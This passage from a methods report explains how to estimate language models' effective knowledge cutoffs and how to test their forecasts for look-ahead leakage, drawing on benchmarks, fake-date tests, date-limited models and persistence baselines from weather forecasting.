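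Small models' cutoffs are harder to estimate. Google states an August 2024 cutoff for two sizes of Gemma 3, but the larger model's score last dropped in May 2024 and the smaller model's in January 2024. The smaller model scored only 0.36 even before that drop. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused 87% of the questions and scored so low throughout that the algorithm found no drop. GPT-3.5 Turbo's last drop, in April 2022, came seven months after its stated cutoff.

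### Measurements on newer models

*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) estimates the cutoffs of more recent models by a different method. Jia named a month and asked each model how the market moved afterwards, repeating the question 20 times for most models. The effective cutoff is the last month for which a model offers a remembered outcome more than 10% of the time. Jia dropped three small models whose answers were no better than chance, because a model that always guesses never appears to reach a cutoff.

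The remaining twelve models had effective cutoffs between December 2023 and October 2025, and seven of them had official dates to compare. GPT-5.5's knowledge ended in June 2025, six months before the date OpenAI states, the same error as in the example at the start of this section. Claude Haiku 4.5's knowledge ended four months before its stated date, and that of two versions of Gemini 2.5 ended seven and eight months before theirs. Claude Sonnet 5's knowledge ended three months before the date up to which Anthropic considers it reliable, which is the more cautious of the two dates Anthropic gives. Llama 3.1 70B's effective cutoff matched its stated date, and GPT-5.4 mini's was a month later than stated.

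These dates depend somewhat on the settings. Moving the 10% threshold to anywhere between 5% and 20% shifted the date by at most one month for nine of the twelve models, but by nine months for Kimi K2.6. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, shifted the date by four months for one of three retested models.

*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tests 67 models, including some of the newest, on their knowledge of one large event. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished its districts, and replaced about 10,000 wards and communes with 3,321. At least 20 of the models knew of the reform. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 could name the new province for all 29 old provinces that had merged into one with a different name. But they gave the right new name for renamed wards only 40%, 65% and 46% of the time, even when the question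 mentioned the reform. A model's effective cutoff can therefore fall after an event for provinces but before the same event for wards.

### What models know and what they claim to know

Asking a model whether it knows each fact would take less work. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026. It contains 1,353 monthly economic figures, 540 month-end share prices and 333 Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. For each figure or price, the model chooses among four values spaced about one typical monthly change apart. For each rate decision, it chooses between raised, lowered and unchanged.

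A model could do well on such questions without remembering anything. Repeating the previous month's figure picks the right option for 47% of the numbers, so Qian and colleagues leave those numbers out when they measure knowledge. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, so the researchers average the accuracies for the three outcomes, and a model that always picks "unchanged" scores only one third. This leaves 1,340 controlled facts, and guessing would get about 27% of them right.

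In a second version of each question, every value appears twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" followed by a best guess. This gives two boundaries for each model. Knowledge ends at the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above

$$T = C + \tfrac{1}{2}(B - C)$$

where $B$ is the model's accuracy for 2015–20 and $C$ is chance. For a model that got 80% right in those years, the threshold would be 53.5%. Claims end at the last quarter in which the share of "I know" answers stays above half its 2015–20 level.

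| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Cutoff the model gives | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | July 2024 | None |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

Llama 3.3 70B continued to generate claims of knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to about chance. When Qian and colleagues lowered the thresholds from a half to a third, this gap stayed at six or seven quarters, but GPT-4o's grew from one quarter to six.

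GPT-5 instead understated what it knew. It got 76% of the controlled facts right but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. Among the facts it said it did not know, it got 75% right for those from before its boundary and 33% for those from after it. The gap between accuracy and claimed knowledge was largest for share prices, where it got 59% right and claimed to know 5%. Part of this gap may be reasonable caution, since picking a price from four options is easier than recalling it. But a test that relied on GPT-5's own claims would miss much of what it knows.

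Comparing the two question sets shows that a model's effective cutoff depends on the kind of fact. On news questions, Llama 3.3 70B's last drop came in September 2023, more than two years after its boundary for financial facts. For GPT-4o, the dates are October 2023 for news and early 2023 for financial facts. A likely reason is that many articles cover a major news story, while few mention a particular month's exchange rate. An examiner who plans to ask about football coaches should therefore use questions about sport to find the cutoff.

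### How to ask

All of these tests assume that answers come from the weights. Jia notes that several newer services turn on web search or other tools by default, so the examiner has to switch them off and record having done so. Refusals also need their own count. LLMLagBench gives a refusal the same score as a wrong answer, so a cautious model can look as if its knowledge ended early, and the Biden–Xi example suggests that some refusals hide knowledge. (How to score an abstention is a separate question, discussed under confidence.)

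The wording of the question can matter even more. Of the 20 models that knew about Vietnam's reform, 14 named only the new province in at most 11% of their answers to plain questions about old addresses. Most of these switched to the new province when the question began with "as of" and a post-reform month, and six gave it every time. Plain questions alone would have placed these models' effective cutoffs before the reform, even though they had learned about it.

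Part of this comes from how the test describes places, since a model may take a question that names an abolished district to be about the old map. When Phan and Nguyen used the new ward names, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 put the new province first 85–93% of the time. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave only the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar preference for older answers in two small OLMo 2 models from the research institute Ai2. When asked to complete sentences about the most recent winner or host of recurring events, the models gave an answer that was current at their cutoff 4% of the time and one that had been correct earlier 81% of the time. After instruction training, they refused 54% of the time and gave the current answer 25% of the time.

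Where the date goes also matters. Phan and Nguyen put today's date in the system prompt of 12 models, with reasoning (the working that some models do before they answer) switched off. Ten of them still gave only the old province in 68–100% of their answers. An "as of" date in the question worked better for all eight models tested with both, though for one the difference could be chance. With reasoning on, it eliminated these answers for seven of eight models. These comparisons used 80 questions, mostly in single runs, and Phan and Nguyen planned them after seeing their first results, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

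This helps interpret the earlier result from van Adrichem and colleagues that a new year in the prompt usually changed the year a model stated (94.6%) but rarely its verb tenses (1.7%). Those rates come from one small OLMo 2 model, which they had trained to use such a prompt. They tried 351 target years, from 1900 to 2250, and counted only exact matches. Other models varied widely. Qwen3.5-27B always stated the new year and shifted its verb tenses 53.3% of the time, while Gemma 3 4B shifted its tenses more often (39.9%) than its stated year (23.1%).

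Phan and Nguyen combined a new date with factual questions, which Van Adrichem and colleagues never did. The date often changed the answer, especially when it was part of the question, but a date cannot supply a fact that the model never learned.

Telling a model to assume an earlier date doesn't move its effective cutoff back. Qian and colleagues told models to assume that it was the end of the month before each fact and to answer as they would have then. With this instruction, GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome 1% of the time, down from 39%, but its accuracy hardly changed, from 76% to 75%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B behaved similarly. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed knowledge more often with the date (46%) than without it (37%), but its accuracy also stayed about the same.

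Adding a date to a question can also introduce errors. When questions included an "as of" date, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 began to give a neighbouring province for wards whose province had not changed, which lowered accuracy on those wards by 18 to 21 points. Questions about unchanged facts will reveal this problem. Some services also add today's date without telling the user. GPT-5.5, which Phan and Nguyen reached through a reseller, gave the correct date in all seven checks. Muse-Glimmer, an open model whose standard chat format includes the date, gave the new province for 55% of plain questions with that format and 9% when the date was removed.

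The test needs more than one run and more than one wording. When Phan and Nguyen repeated the same questions, overall rates changed by up to 10 points. Adding a system prompt that said only that the model was a helpful assistant changed some results by up to 45 points.

### A procedure

An examiner can combine these methods as follows, separately for each kind of fact.

1. Collect about 30 questions a month, from three years before the stated cutoff until several months after the model's release. Leave out those that someone could answer by repeating the previous value.
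2. Turn tools off, fix the model version, system prompt and reasoning setting, and check whether the service adds a date. Ask each question both plainly and with an "as of" date, in two or three phrasings, several times each.
3. Sort the answers into correct, formerly correct, otherwise wrong and refused.
4. Calculate accuracy for a period well before the stated cutoff ($B$) and for the months after release ($C$). Accuracy after release is a better floor than theoretical chance because it includes successful inferences as well as lucky guesses. If $B$ is barely higher than $C$, the test can't find a boundary for this model.
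5. Take as the effective cutoff the last month in which the three-month average stays above the midpoint between $B$ and $C$. With 90 questions in each average, the standard error is about 5 points, which is small compared with a fall from 80% to 27%.
6. Draw 1,000 random samples of the questions, with replacement, keeping questions about the same event together. Repeat the last two steps on each sample, and use the middle 95% of the dates as the uncertainty range. Widen the range if another phrasing, or a threshold at one third or two thirds of the way from $C$ to $B$, gives a date outside it.
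7. Give the same questions to a model with a much later cutoff. If its accuracy falls at the same date, the questions probably became harder.

The plain and dated questions may give different cutoffs. Lead time should run from the later one, which is closer to the limit of what the model could have learned. If the plain questions give an earlier date, the model has newer knowledge that it doesn't use by default, which is a different problem from outdated knowledge.

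Suppose this procedure puts the effective cutoff in the worked example between 15 and 21 months before the test. The expected score for persistence is then between 75.2% and 80.4%. The model's score of 66% is below this range, so the model does worse than persistence wherever the cutoff falls between those dates.

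## Waiting for new events or simulating an earlier date

After finding where a model's knowledge ends, an examiner chooses which dates to ask about. The examiner can ask about events from after the cutoff, which the model can't have seen (economists call this an out-of-sample test), or ask about earlier events and tell the model to answer as if they had not happened yet (a pseudo out-of-sample test).

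Simulating an earlier date gives far more data. A model whose knowledge ended 18 months ago can be tested on only six new quarterly growth figures, while the official US series goes back to 1947. The risk is *look-ahead leakage*, the use of later information in a test meant to simulate an earlier date. Stark and Croushore could avoid it because their forecasting model was simple enough to re-estimate on every old vintage of the data. Retraining a large language model for every past date would cost far too much, so most researchers add an instruction to the prompt instead.

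### Why an instruction to forget is not enough

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, argue that no such instruction can make the test valid. Write $\theta$ for the weights of the real model and $\theta_t$ for the weights that the same training would have produced from text up to an earlier date $t$. The researcher wants the earlier model's forecast,

$$Y^* = \delta(\theta_t, Q)$$

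where $Q$ is the question and $\delta$ is the process that turns weights and a prompt into an answer. But the researcher only has

$$Y = \delta(\theta, Q + P)$$

where $P$ is the instruction to ignore later events. The instruction changes the prompt and leaves the weights as they were. If $Y$ turns out right, the model may have forecast well, or it may have recalled the outcome. If $Y$ turns out wrong, the model may have forecast badly, or it may have imitated a forecaster of the time while its weights held the answer. Any $Y$ is compatible with any $Y^*$, so the test can't identify the model's skill. Further training to make the model forget runs into the same problem, because its answers don't reveal whether it has lost the information or only stopped giving it.

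Leakage can also affect tasks other than forecasting. A model that has read about the 2008 crash may label a 2007 article on housing as negative, whereas a model trained only on text up to 2007 would have called it optimistic. Extracting names, dates and reported figures from a text is mostly safe, since later events don't change the right answer.

The proof shows that answers alone can't settle the question without further assumptions, but not that every simulated forecast is a memory. Experiments are needed to measure how much a model recalls. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o, which had an October 2023 cutoff, for past economic and market figures, giving it only the name of the series and the date. They also showed it each day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* and asked when they had appeared.

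| | January 1990 to September 2023 | From October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Quarterly growth, average error | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| S&P 500 daily close, average error | 0.6% | 16.9% |
| Headlines, right month and year | 90% | 21% |

The later figures cover only six quarters for growth and 17 months for unemployment, but 292 days for the share index. Almost all of the model's later guesses for the index were too low, which would happen if it were repeating an old level while the market rose.

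When the prompt included the previous two days' closing levels, the error after the cutoff fell to 0.64%, close to the 0.50% from before the cutoff. This is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because share indexes rarely move much in a day and repeating the last close would probably have done about as well. The model got the direction of the change right 81% of the time before the cutoff and 54% after it.

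Lopez-Lira and colleagues then told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked for growth figures up to 2023. When this instruction appeared only in the system prompt, the model correctly placed growth above or below 2.5% in 98% of the quarters after 2010, the same share as before 2010. When the question repeated the instruction, the model declined to answer for 38 of 51 quarters and got 69% of the rest right. The model may have withheld what it knew, although this result looks more like forgetting. The date instruction in FinDendro likewise changed models' claims far more than their accuracy.

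Hiding names and dates doesn't reliably work either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed companies, numbers, places and dates from the opening statements of earnings calls, in which executives present results to investors. GPT-4o still identified Apple every time and gave the right quarter and year for 93% of Apple's calls. It identified 66% of calls by large companies and 31% of those by small ones.

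### The fake date tests

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) look for leakage by giving a model the same economic data under two dates. A model that uses only the data and the older knowledge it is allowed should make the same forecast under both dates.

1. Choose a real date, such as 15 May 2005, and collect the latest US figures available then: an interest rate of 3.0%, growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%.
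2. Give the model these figures and tell it to use no other knowledge from after 15 May 2002. The three-year gap is meant to exclude what the model knows about conditions in 2005.
3. Ask 100 times for the interest rate a year ahead.
4. Keep the figures and the 2002 limit, but say that today is 15 February 2030, well after the model's release. Ask another 100 times for the rate a year ahead.
5. For each possible interest rate, compare the share of forecasts at or below it in the two sets, and take the largest gap. Then shuffle the 200 forecasts between the sets 10,000 times and count how often chance produces a gap that large.

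The second test moves the limit to the real date, here 15 May 2005, as most forecasting studies do. A difference can then come from leakage or from what Eliseev and Seleznev call context bias, which is knowledge of then-current conditions that the prompt doesn't mention. A forecaster in 2005 would also have had that knowledge, but a frozen model lacks such knowledge of the present. A simulated test can therefore overstate the model's live performance even without leakage.

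Eliseev and Seleznev tested three open models (Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1) on forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth from 80 dates between 2005 and 2025. Every model failed both tests on every variable, even after a strict correction for making 80 comparisons.

The gaps were especially large around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. The figures for November 2008 were an interest rate of 1%, growth of 0.8% and inflation of 3.7%. The models mostly treated these as the start of a recession when given the real date, but gave more weight to the risk of rising inflation when given the 2030 date. DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations for 2008 didn't always mention real events and often sounded like ordinary economic reasoning, so reading them would not have revealed the problem.

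These failures are weaker evidence of look-ahead leakage than they may seem. In the first-test answers that Eliseev and Seleznev checked by hand, the models often used events between the limit and the forecast date, such as the interest-rate cuts before November 2008, but seldom used events after the forecast date. Using the cuts breaks the instruction, but a forecaster in November 2008 would have known about them. In a clearer case of leakage from the second test, Qwen3 was told that it was August 2008 but cited the sharp fall in oil prices of late 2008 and early 2009.

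A model may also respond to the date itself. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev set the limit close to the models' release and varied the forecast date up to 2035. Some forecasts changed, and Qwen3's growth forecasts had a seasonal pattern, but in most cases the variation was much smaller than the gaps between forecasts for real and fake dates. A model could pass the tests despite using leaked information, if that information shifted both sets of forecasts equally.

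### ChatMacro: the same forecasts, live and simulated

Running a live test as well as a simulated one can show how much the simulated test overstates a model's performance. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) did this in *ChatMacro* with GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model when they set up the experiment in April 2024. Every hour from 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025, they asked it for US consumer price inflation in the current month and each of the next 12. The prompt gave the date and told the model to use only information available by then. The model had no internet access.

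In October 2025 they sent essentially the same prompt with every date from 1 January 2019 to 30 April 2024. They averaged the forecasts within each month and compared the current-month forecasts with official inflation. Their benchmark was the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's nowcast, a daily estimate of the current month's inflation. OpenAI has given both April and December 2023 as the model's cutoff, and the researchers used April.

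| | Simulated, before cutoff (January 2019 to April 2023) | Simulated, after cutoff (May 2023 to April 2024) | Live (May 2024 to June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, mean squared error | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.080 |
| Cleveland Fed, mean squared error | 0.098 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| Ratio of the two | 2.2 | 12.8 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, wrong direction | 24% | 67% | 54% |
| Cleveland Fed, wrong direction | 18% | 8% | 15% |

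GPT-4 Turbo's error was smallest in the live period, but inflation was also much steadier then and so easier to forecast. The ratio accounts for this. The simulated forecasts followed the large rise and fall in inflation after 2020, but their squared error was more than twice the Cleveland Fed's, so Alam and colleagues are a little generous in calling them comparable to existing benchmarks. In the live period, the model got the direction of change wrong more often than right.

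The live forecasts for later months were also stale. Each month's 12-month path began at about the same level and ran almost parallel to the previous ones, regardless of how inflation had changed in between.

Alam and colleagues also found what looks like direct recall. When they told the model that it was May 2021 and asked it to forecast inflation for May 2022, 17.5% of its forecasts were exactly 8.6%. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, and the true figure for May 2022 was 8.5%.

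The forecasts in the middle column of the table were simulated, but compared with the Cleveland Fed's they were at least as poor as the live ones. The decline therefore began around the cutoff, not when live testing started. Simulating dates after the cutoff would have shown the same decline without a year of hourly questions.

The experiment tests only one model, which is now old, and only at 12 and 14 months after its cutoff. It also doesn't separate poor forecasting from a lack of current data, since the Cleveland Fed had current data and GPT-4 Turbo did not. Adding the top ten results of a web search to the prompt made the forecasts move more but did not necessarily improve them.

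### Models trained only on older text

Some researchers have trained models on text that ends at a fixed date, which supplies $\theta_t$ itself. ChronoGPT has a version for the end of every year from 1999 to 2024, and DatedGPT has one for every year from 2013 to 2024. If the dates on the training texts are right, the 2011 version of ChronoGPT can't recall anything from 2012.

Date-limited models tend to be small because every date needs its own training. ChronoGPT has about 1.55 billion weights and DatedGPT about 1.3 billion. Eliseev and Seleznev note that all the date-limited models they know of are several orders of magnitude smaller than modern language models. If a small model forecasts 2012 badly, a large one with the same cutoff might still have done well. Size may matter less for narrow tasks. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) cites work in which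 ChronoGPT predicted next-day share returns about as usefully as a much larger Llama model.

Date-limited models can also serve as a control group for memory tests. Arunkumar and colleagues asked models whether US growth had been above or below 2% in each of the 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024. They scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one. Guessing should give 0.5.

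But models that could not have seen the answers in training sometimes scored above 0.5. The version of ChronoGPT whose training data ends in 2011 scored 0.60 on the quarters after 2011. It scored 0.64 over the whole period, but that includes quarters its training data could have covered. The model may have learned general associations between dates and growth that happened to hold in later quarters. A score above 0.5 is therefore not enough to show that a model has memorized the answers.

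ChronoGPT scored 0.48 when each quarter was given to a version whose training data ended before the outcome. Six of seven modern open models scored significantly higher, so they have probably memorized which years had strong growth. Their lead over the 2024 version of ChronoGPT, whose training data could also have included every outcome, was only 0.02 to 0.19, and none of those leads was statistically significant after correcting for seven comparisons.

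Arunkumar and colleagues then tested whether this memory improves forecasts. The models read Federal Reserve statements and minutes, and a separate statistical model used their output to estimate growth in 50 quarters between 2012 and 2024. Modern models reduced the typical error by at most a few percent compared with date-limited ones, and which group did better depended on which pandemic year the researchers left out. With 50 quarters, a difference had to be at least 8.8–13.1% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the result can't rule out a modest benefit from leakage.

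The study also warns against the common shortcut of estimating from a model's word probabilities whether it saw a given document in training, because these scores mostly separated documents by period and type. If the training text is public, counting how often a document's exact passages appear in it is more reliable. Such counts showed that the Federal Reserve documents in the training text of OLMo 2, an open model, ended on 2 November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff.

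### Old knowledge and forecasting ability

Systems that search for news before answering show that language models can forecast, despite GPT-4 Turbo's stale inflation forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI bots and professional forecasters give probabilities for the same future events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals finished ahead of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Four of the professionals still beat every bot individually.

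For a question that resolves yes, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability divided by the professionals'. If the professionals give 60% to an event that then happens, a gap of 0.26 points is equivalent to the bots giving it 59.8%. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points, equivalent to the bots giving it 49%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, on a separate benchmark, AI has likely matched people with exceptional forecasting records.

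The knowledge in these bots' weights can be old. In the spring 2026 tournament, the best of Metaculus's own 65 bots used GPT-5.1, whose accuracy in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* dropped for events dated from about 15 months before the tournament began. The bot's program summarized recent news and put it in the prompt with the day's date. It also included a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. This approach is close to a persistence forecast that starts from the day's news instead of the training cutoff.

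The contribution of search itself is less clear. Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, but differed in their search tools, and one had no search at all. Their scores were too close to show that search helped. Every bot received some background with each question, so even the one without search had some current information.

A good forecasting score for a product that includes search doesn't mean that the model's stored facts are current, so an examiner should test the product and the model without search separately. Combining search with a simulated date brings back the risk of leakage, because a search may return pages written after that date. FutureSearch, which runs forecasting tests on AI systems, adds that a model trained closer to the simulated date may search better because it knows the recent news, even if it doesn't know the outcome.

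### Choosing a design

Testing a model for outdated answers usually requires neither waiting for new events nor simulating an earlier date. The examiner can ask about changes between the model's effective cutoff and today, since the current answers can be looked up but are not in the training data. If the cutoff is in doubt, it is safer to use only changes since the model's release.

Older models with downloadable weights can be tested at long lead times without waiting for new events. Llama 2, with its September 2022 cutoff, can be tested at a lead time of more than four years, though newer models may behave differently. An older model can also be the better choice for simulating a past period. *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, published by the Bank of England, found that later GPT releases gave answers indicating higher perceived inflation, which made them unsuitable for simulating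 a survey from before the price shock.

Simulating a date inside the training period makes sense only when the question is about the past, such as whether a method would have predicted earlier recessions. Date-limited models are the sound choice for this. An ordinary model can leak later information, and the figures it recalls may also mix first releases with later revisions, as Crane and colleagues found.

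The number of questions needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference $d$ at the usual 5% threshold, an examiner needs about

$$n = 7.85\,\frac{\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

questions, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference from one question to the next. Halving the difference means asking four times as many questions.

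In the worked example, the model scored 11.7 points below persistence. Suppose exactly one of the two is right on 20% of the questions. Then $\sigma^2$ is about 0.19, and 107 questions are enough to detect the gap. The uncertainty reported for the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament implies a $\sigma$ of about 18 points. Confirming a true gap of 0.26 points would take about 38,000 questions, but the spring comparison had 99.

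| What the examiner wants to know | Design | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| How the model's stored answers compare with persistence | Questions about the period after the cutoff, search off | About 110 questions for a 12-point gap, 620 for 5 points, 3,900 for 2 points |
| How well a system with search forecasts | Live questions, asked before anyone knows the outcome | About 100 questions for a 5-point gap in Metaculus's score, 1,700 for 1.25 points |
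| Whether a method would have worked in past decades | Models trained only up to each date | 50 quarters for a 9–13% difference in error; about 430 for 3% |
| Whether a simulated date leaks | Fake date test, plus memory questions scored against date-limited models | With 80 dates and 100 forecasts per version, a gap of about 28 points at any one date |

These numbers assume independent questions, so it is better to draw the sample from many separate events.

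Collecting the 430 quarters in the table would take more than a century, so a live test of a single quarterly series won't detect a small difference. Asking about many series or countries helps, to the extent that they don't all move together.

Some studies report a large simulated test as the main result and add a few months of later data as a check. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that this check has little value, because a small sample can't distinguish skill from memory. With 17 monthly questions, for instance, a score of 53% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 29% to 77%. If there are enough later data to be informative, they should be the main result.

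## Choosing a baseline from weather forecasting

*Forecast verification* includes an invented year of rain forecasts. A weather service predicts rain on 120 days, and 82 of them turn out wet. It predicts no rain on the other 245 days, and 222 of them stay dry. The service is right on 304 of the 365 days, or 83%. But 260 days are dry, so someone who predicted "no rain" every day would have been right 71% of the time.

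Forecasters allow for this with a skill score:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{baseline}}$$

*Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* describes the skill score as the gain over a reference forecast, or baseline, divided by the gain a perfect forecast would bring. A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who only matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative score. If the underlying metric is an error, which is zero for a perfect forecast, the skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's error to the baseline's.

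Compared with a forecast of "no rain" every day, the weather service has a skill of (304 − 260) / (365 − 260) = 0.42. Someone who predicts rain on 120 days chosen at random would be right on about 209 days, and compared with that baseline, the service's skill is 0.61. The service's forecasts are the same in both cases, so a skill score means little without its baseline. Random chance is often the easiest baseline to beat, and the guide warns that it is usually not the best comparison.

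### When persistence beats climatology

Murphy (1992) writes in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* that forecasters generally agree the baseline should be the most accurate naive method. By then, meteorologists had known for more than 30 years when persistence is more accurate than climatology, and that a mixture of the two is more accurate than either. Murphy was surprised that this knowledge had hardly affected how they graded forecasts.

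The conditions follow from a short calculation. Take a quantity such as temperature, measured as the difference from normal for the time of year. Assume it is stationary, meaning that its average (here zero) and variance $s^2$ stay constant. Let $X_0$ be its value on the start date, $X_t$ its value on the target date, and $r$ the correlation between the two.

A climatology forecast is always zero, so its error is $X_t$ itself and its mean squared error is $s^2$. A persistence forecast is $X_0$, which gives

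$$E[(X_t - X_0)^2] = s^2 + s^2 - 2rs^2 = 2(1-r)s^2$$

A mixture multiplies the last value by some weight $w$ between 0 and 1, which pulls it towards normal. Its mean squared error is $(1 - 2wr + w^2)s^2$, which reaches its minimum of $(1-r^2)s^2$ when $w = r$.

Persistence therefore beats climatology only when $2(1-r)$ is less than 1, which means that $r$ must exceed 0.5.

| Correlation | Climatology | Persistence | Best mixture |
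|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.00 s² | 0.40 s² | 0.36 s² |
| 0.5 | 1.00 s² | 1.00 s² | 0.75 s² |
| 0.3 | 1.00 s² | 1.40 s² | 0.91 s² |
| 0 | 1.00 s² | 2.00 s² | 1.00 s² |

If today is 5 degrees warmer than normal, the best mixture predicts 4 degrees above normal when the correlation is 0.8, and 1.5 degrees above when it is 0.3. Persistence predicts 5 degrees above normal in both cases. When the correlation is zero, persistence compares two unrelated days, so its typical error is √2 times that of climatology, or about 41% larger. ECMWF (2015), the European weather-forecasting centre, gives the same level for persistence at long range.

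*Predictability experiments with persistence forecasts in a red-noise atmosphere* (Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm, 1994) splits the persistence error into two parts. The first, $(1-r^2)s^2$, comes from random events after the start date, which no forecast based on the start value can avoid. The second, $(1-r)^2s^2$, comes from ignoring that unusual values tend to return to normal. The mixture removes this second part, which is $0.04s^2$ at a correlation of 0.8 and $0.49s^2$ at 0.3.

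The better baseline also depends on lead time, because the correlation weakens as the target date moves further away. In the simplified atmosphere that Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm study, the correlation shrinks by the same factor at every step. Persistence beats climatology for about 3.1 steps if the correlation is 0.8 after one step, but for only 0.6 of a step if it is 0.3.

Persistence does worst when the starting value is extreme. US inflation was about 8.5% in May 2022. For a model whose knowledge ended then, "inflation is still 8.5%" would be an easy baseline to beat. The mixture of the starting value and the long-run average would predict 4.3% if the average were 2.5% and the correlation were 0.3.

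The choice of baseline can change a forecaster's skill score considerably. If the correlation is 0.8 and the forecaster's mean squared error is 0.30 s², the skill score is 0.70 against climatology, 0.25 against persistence and 0.17 against the best mixture of the two. Murphy expected many published skill scores to fall if forecasters adopted the mixture as their standard.

Real correlations vary a lot, even within a small country. Van den Dool and Nap (1981), in *An explanation of persistence in monthly mean temperatures in the Netherlands*, compared each month's average temperature with the next month's, using records at least 50 years long. At De Bilt, an inland site, the correlation peaked at about 0.4 in late winter and late summer and was negligible in parts of spring and autumn. For North Sea surface water, it was at least 0.6 for most of the year. By squared error, climatology is the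 better baseline for the air at De Bilt, and persistence is better for the sea.

The threshold of 0.5 applies only to squared errors. Van den Dool and Nap also sorted the temperatures into three equally likely classes (below normal, normal and above normal) and predicted that each month would repeat the previous month's class. At De Bilt, these predictions were right 6 percentage points more often than chance over the year, although the correlation there was never much above 0.4. Most questions about facts have right and wrong answers, so they need a different threshold.

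### Is persistence too strict?

Mittermaier (2007), in *The impact of using persistence as a reference on forecast skill*, asks whether a forecasting model run on an expensive supercomputer adds significant value over persistence, the forecast that tomorrow will be like today. The fuller study, *The Potential Impact of Using Persistence as a Reference Forecast* (2008), scored the UK Met Office's 2006 forecasts of precipitation, cloud and visibility against both chance and persistence. Mittermaier concludes that persistence is the harder test, but that its accuracy can vary a good deal, which makes the skill score vary even when the forecasts are no better or worse.

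Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm quote another argument for persistence as a baseline, from van den Dool. Predicting change is the essence of forecasting, and only a forecast that beats persistence shows any skill at it.

A reply in the comments on *How Good Have ENSO Forecasts Been Lately?* (2014), an article about El Niño on a US government climate site, points out that persistence has value in its own right. This is a good objection to treating persistence as zero skill, since one could count it as part of the forecast instead. The Dutch temperatures support the objection. Van den Dool and Nap found that persistence was strongest near the coast and weakened inland, and they attributed much of this persistence to the North Sea, which holds on to unusual warmth or cold and passes it to the air. So someone who predicts another warm month on the Dutch coast is using real information, even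 if they know nothing about the sea.

The same is true of a language model that still names the right prime minister 18 months after its cutoff. It had to learn the name, and the answer is useful. A model that had learned every fact and predicted no changes would have zero skill against a persistence baseline.

So a model with zero skill can still be useful. Mason (2012), in *Seasonal and longer-range forecasts*, notes that skill is relative and that people often fail to specify in what respect one set of forecasts is better than another. Guessing is the sensible baseline for measuring how much a model has learned, while persistence is the baseline for testing whether it is any better than an old reference book. The comparison with persistence is more useful for studying outdated knowledge, but the examiner should publish plain accuracy next to it.

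### Baselines for facts

For a language model, the persistence baseline is the answer that was true at the effective cutoff. The examiner should take this answer from a vintage, such as a copy of a database saved at the time, rather than from the model. If the examiner asked the model who held each post at its cutoff, the baseline would contain the model's gaps and mistakes, and the test would show little more than whether the model's answers are consistent with each other.

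A database with dated entries can stand in for a vintage. Elbadry and colleagues used a copy of Wikidata from 27 April 2026 to extract each holder's start and end dates for 1,342 facts about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners. These dates show who held each position on a given model's cutoff date. Such a copy includes corrections made after the cutoff, which should matter little for football coaches but can matter a lot for economic figures. For economic figures, the baseline is the last figure published by the cutoff, without later revisions.

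A weather forecaster's persistence baseline is updated with new observations each day, whereas one fixed at a model's training cutoff keeps getting older. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) also uses a recent value, finding that the latest AI benchmark score predicts the next one better than the historical average does. For values that change quickly, an 18-month-old figure is a weaker baseline, so beating it proves less.

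The climatology forecast depends on the kind of fact. For a recurring event, it is the most common outcome. The Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged in 78% of the months in FinDendro, so the forecast for any month is "unchanged". For a question about who holds a post, it is the person who has held the post most often, which is usually a poor guess.

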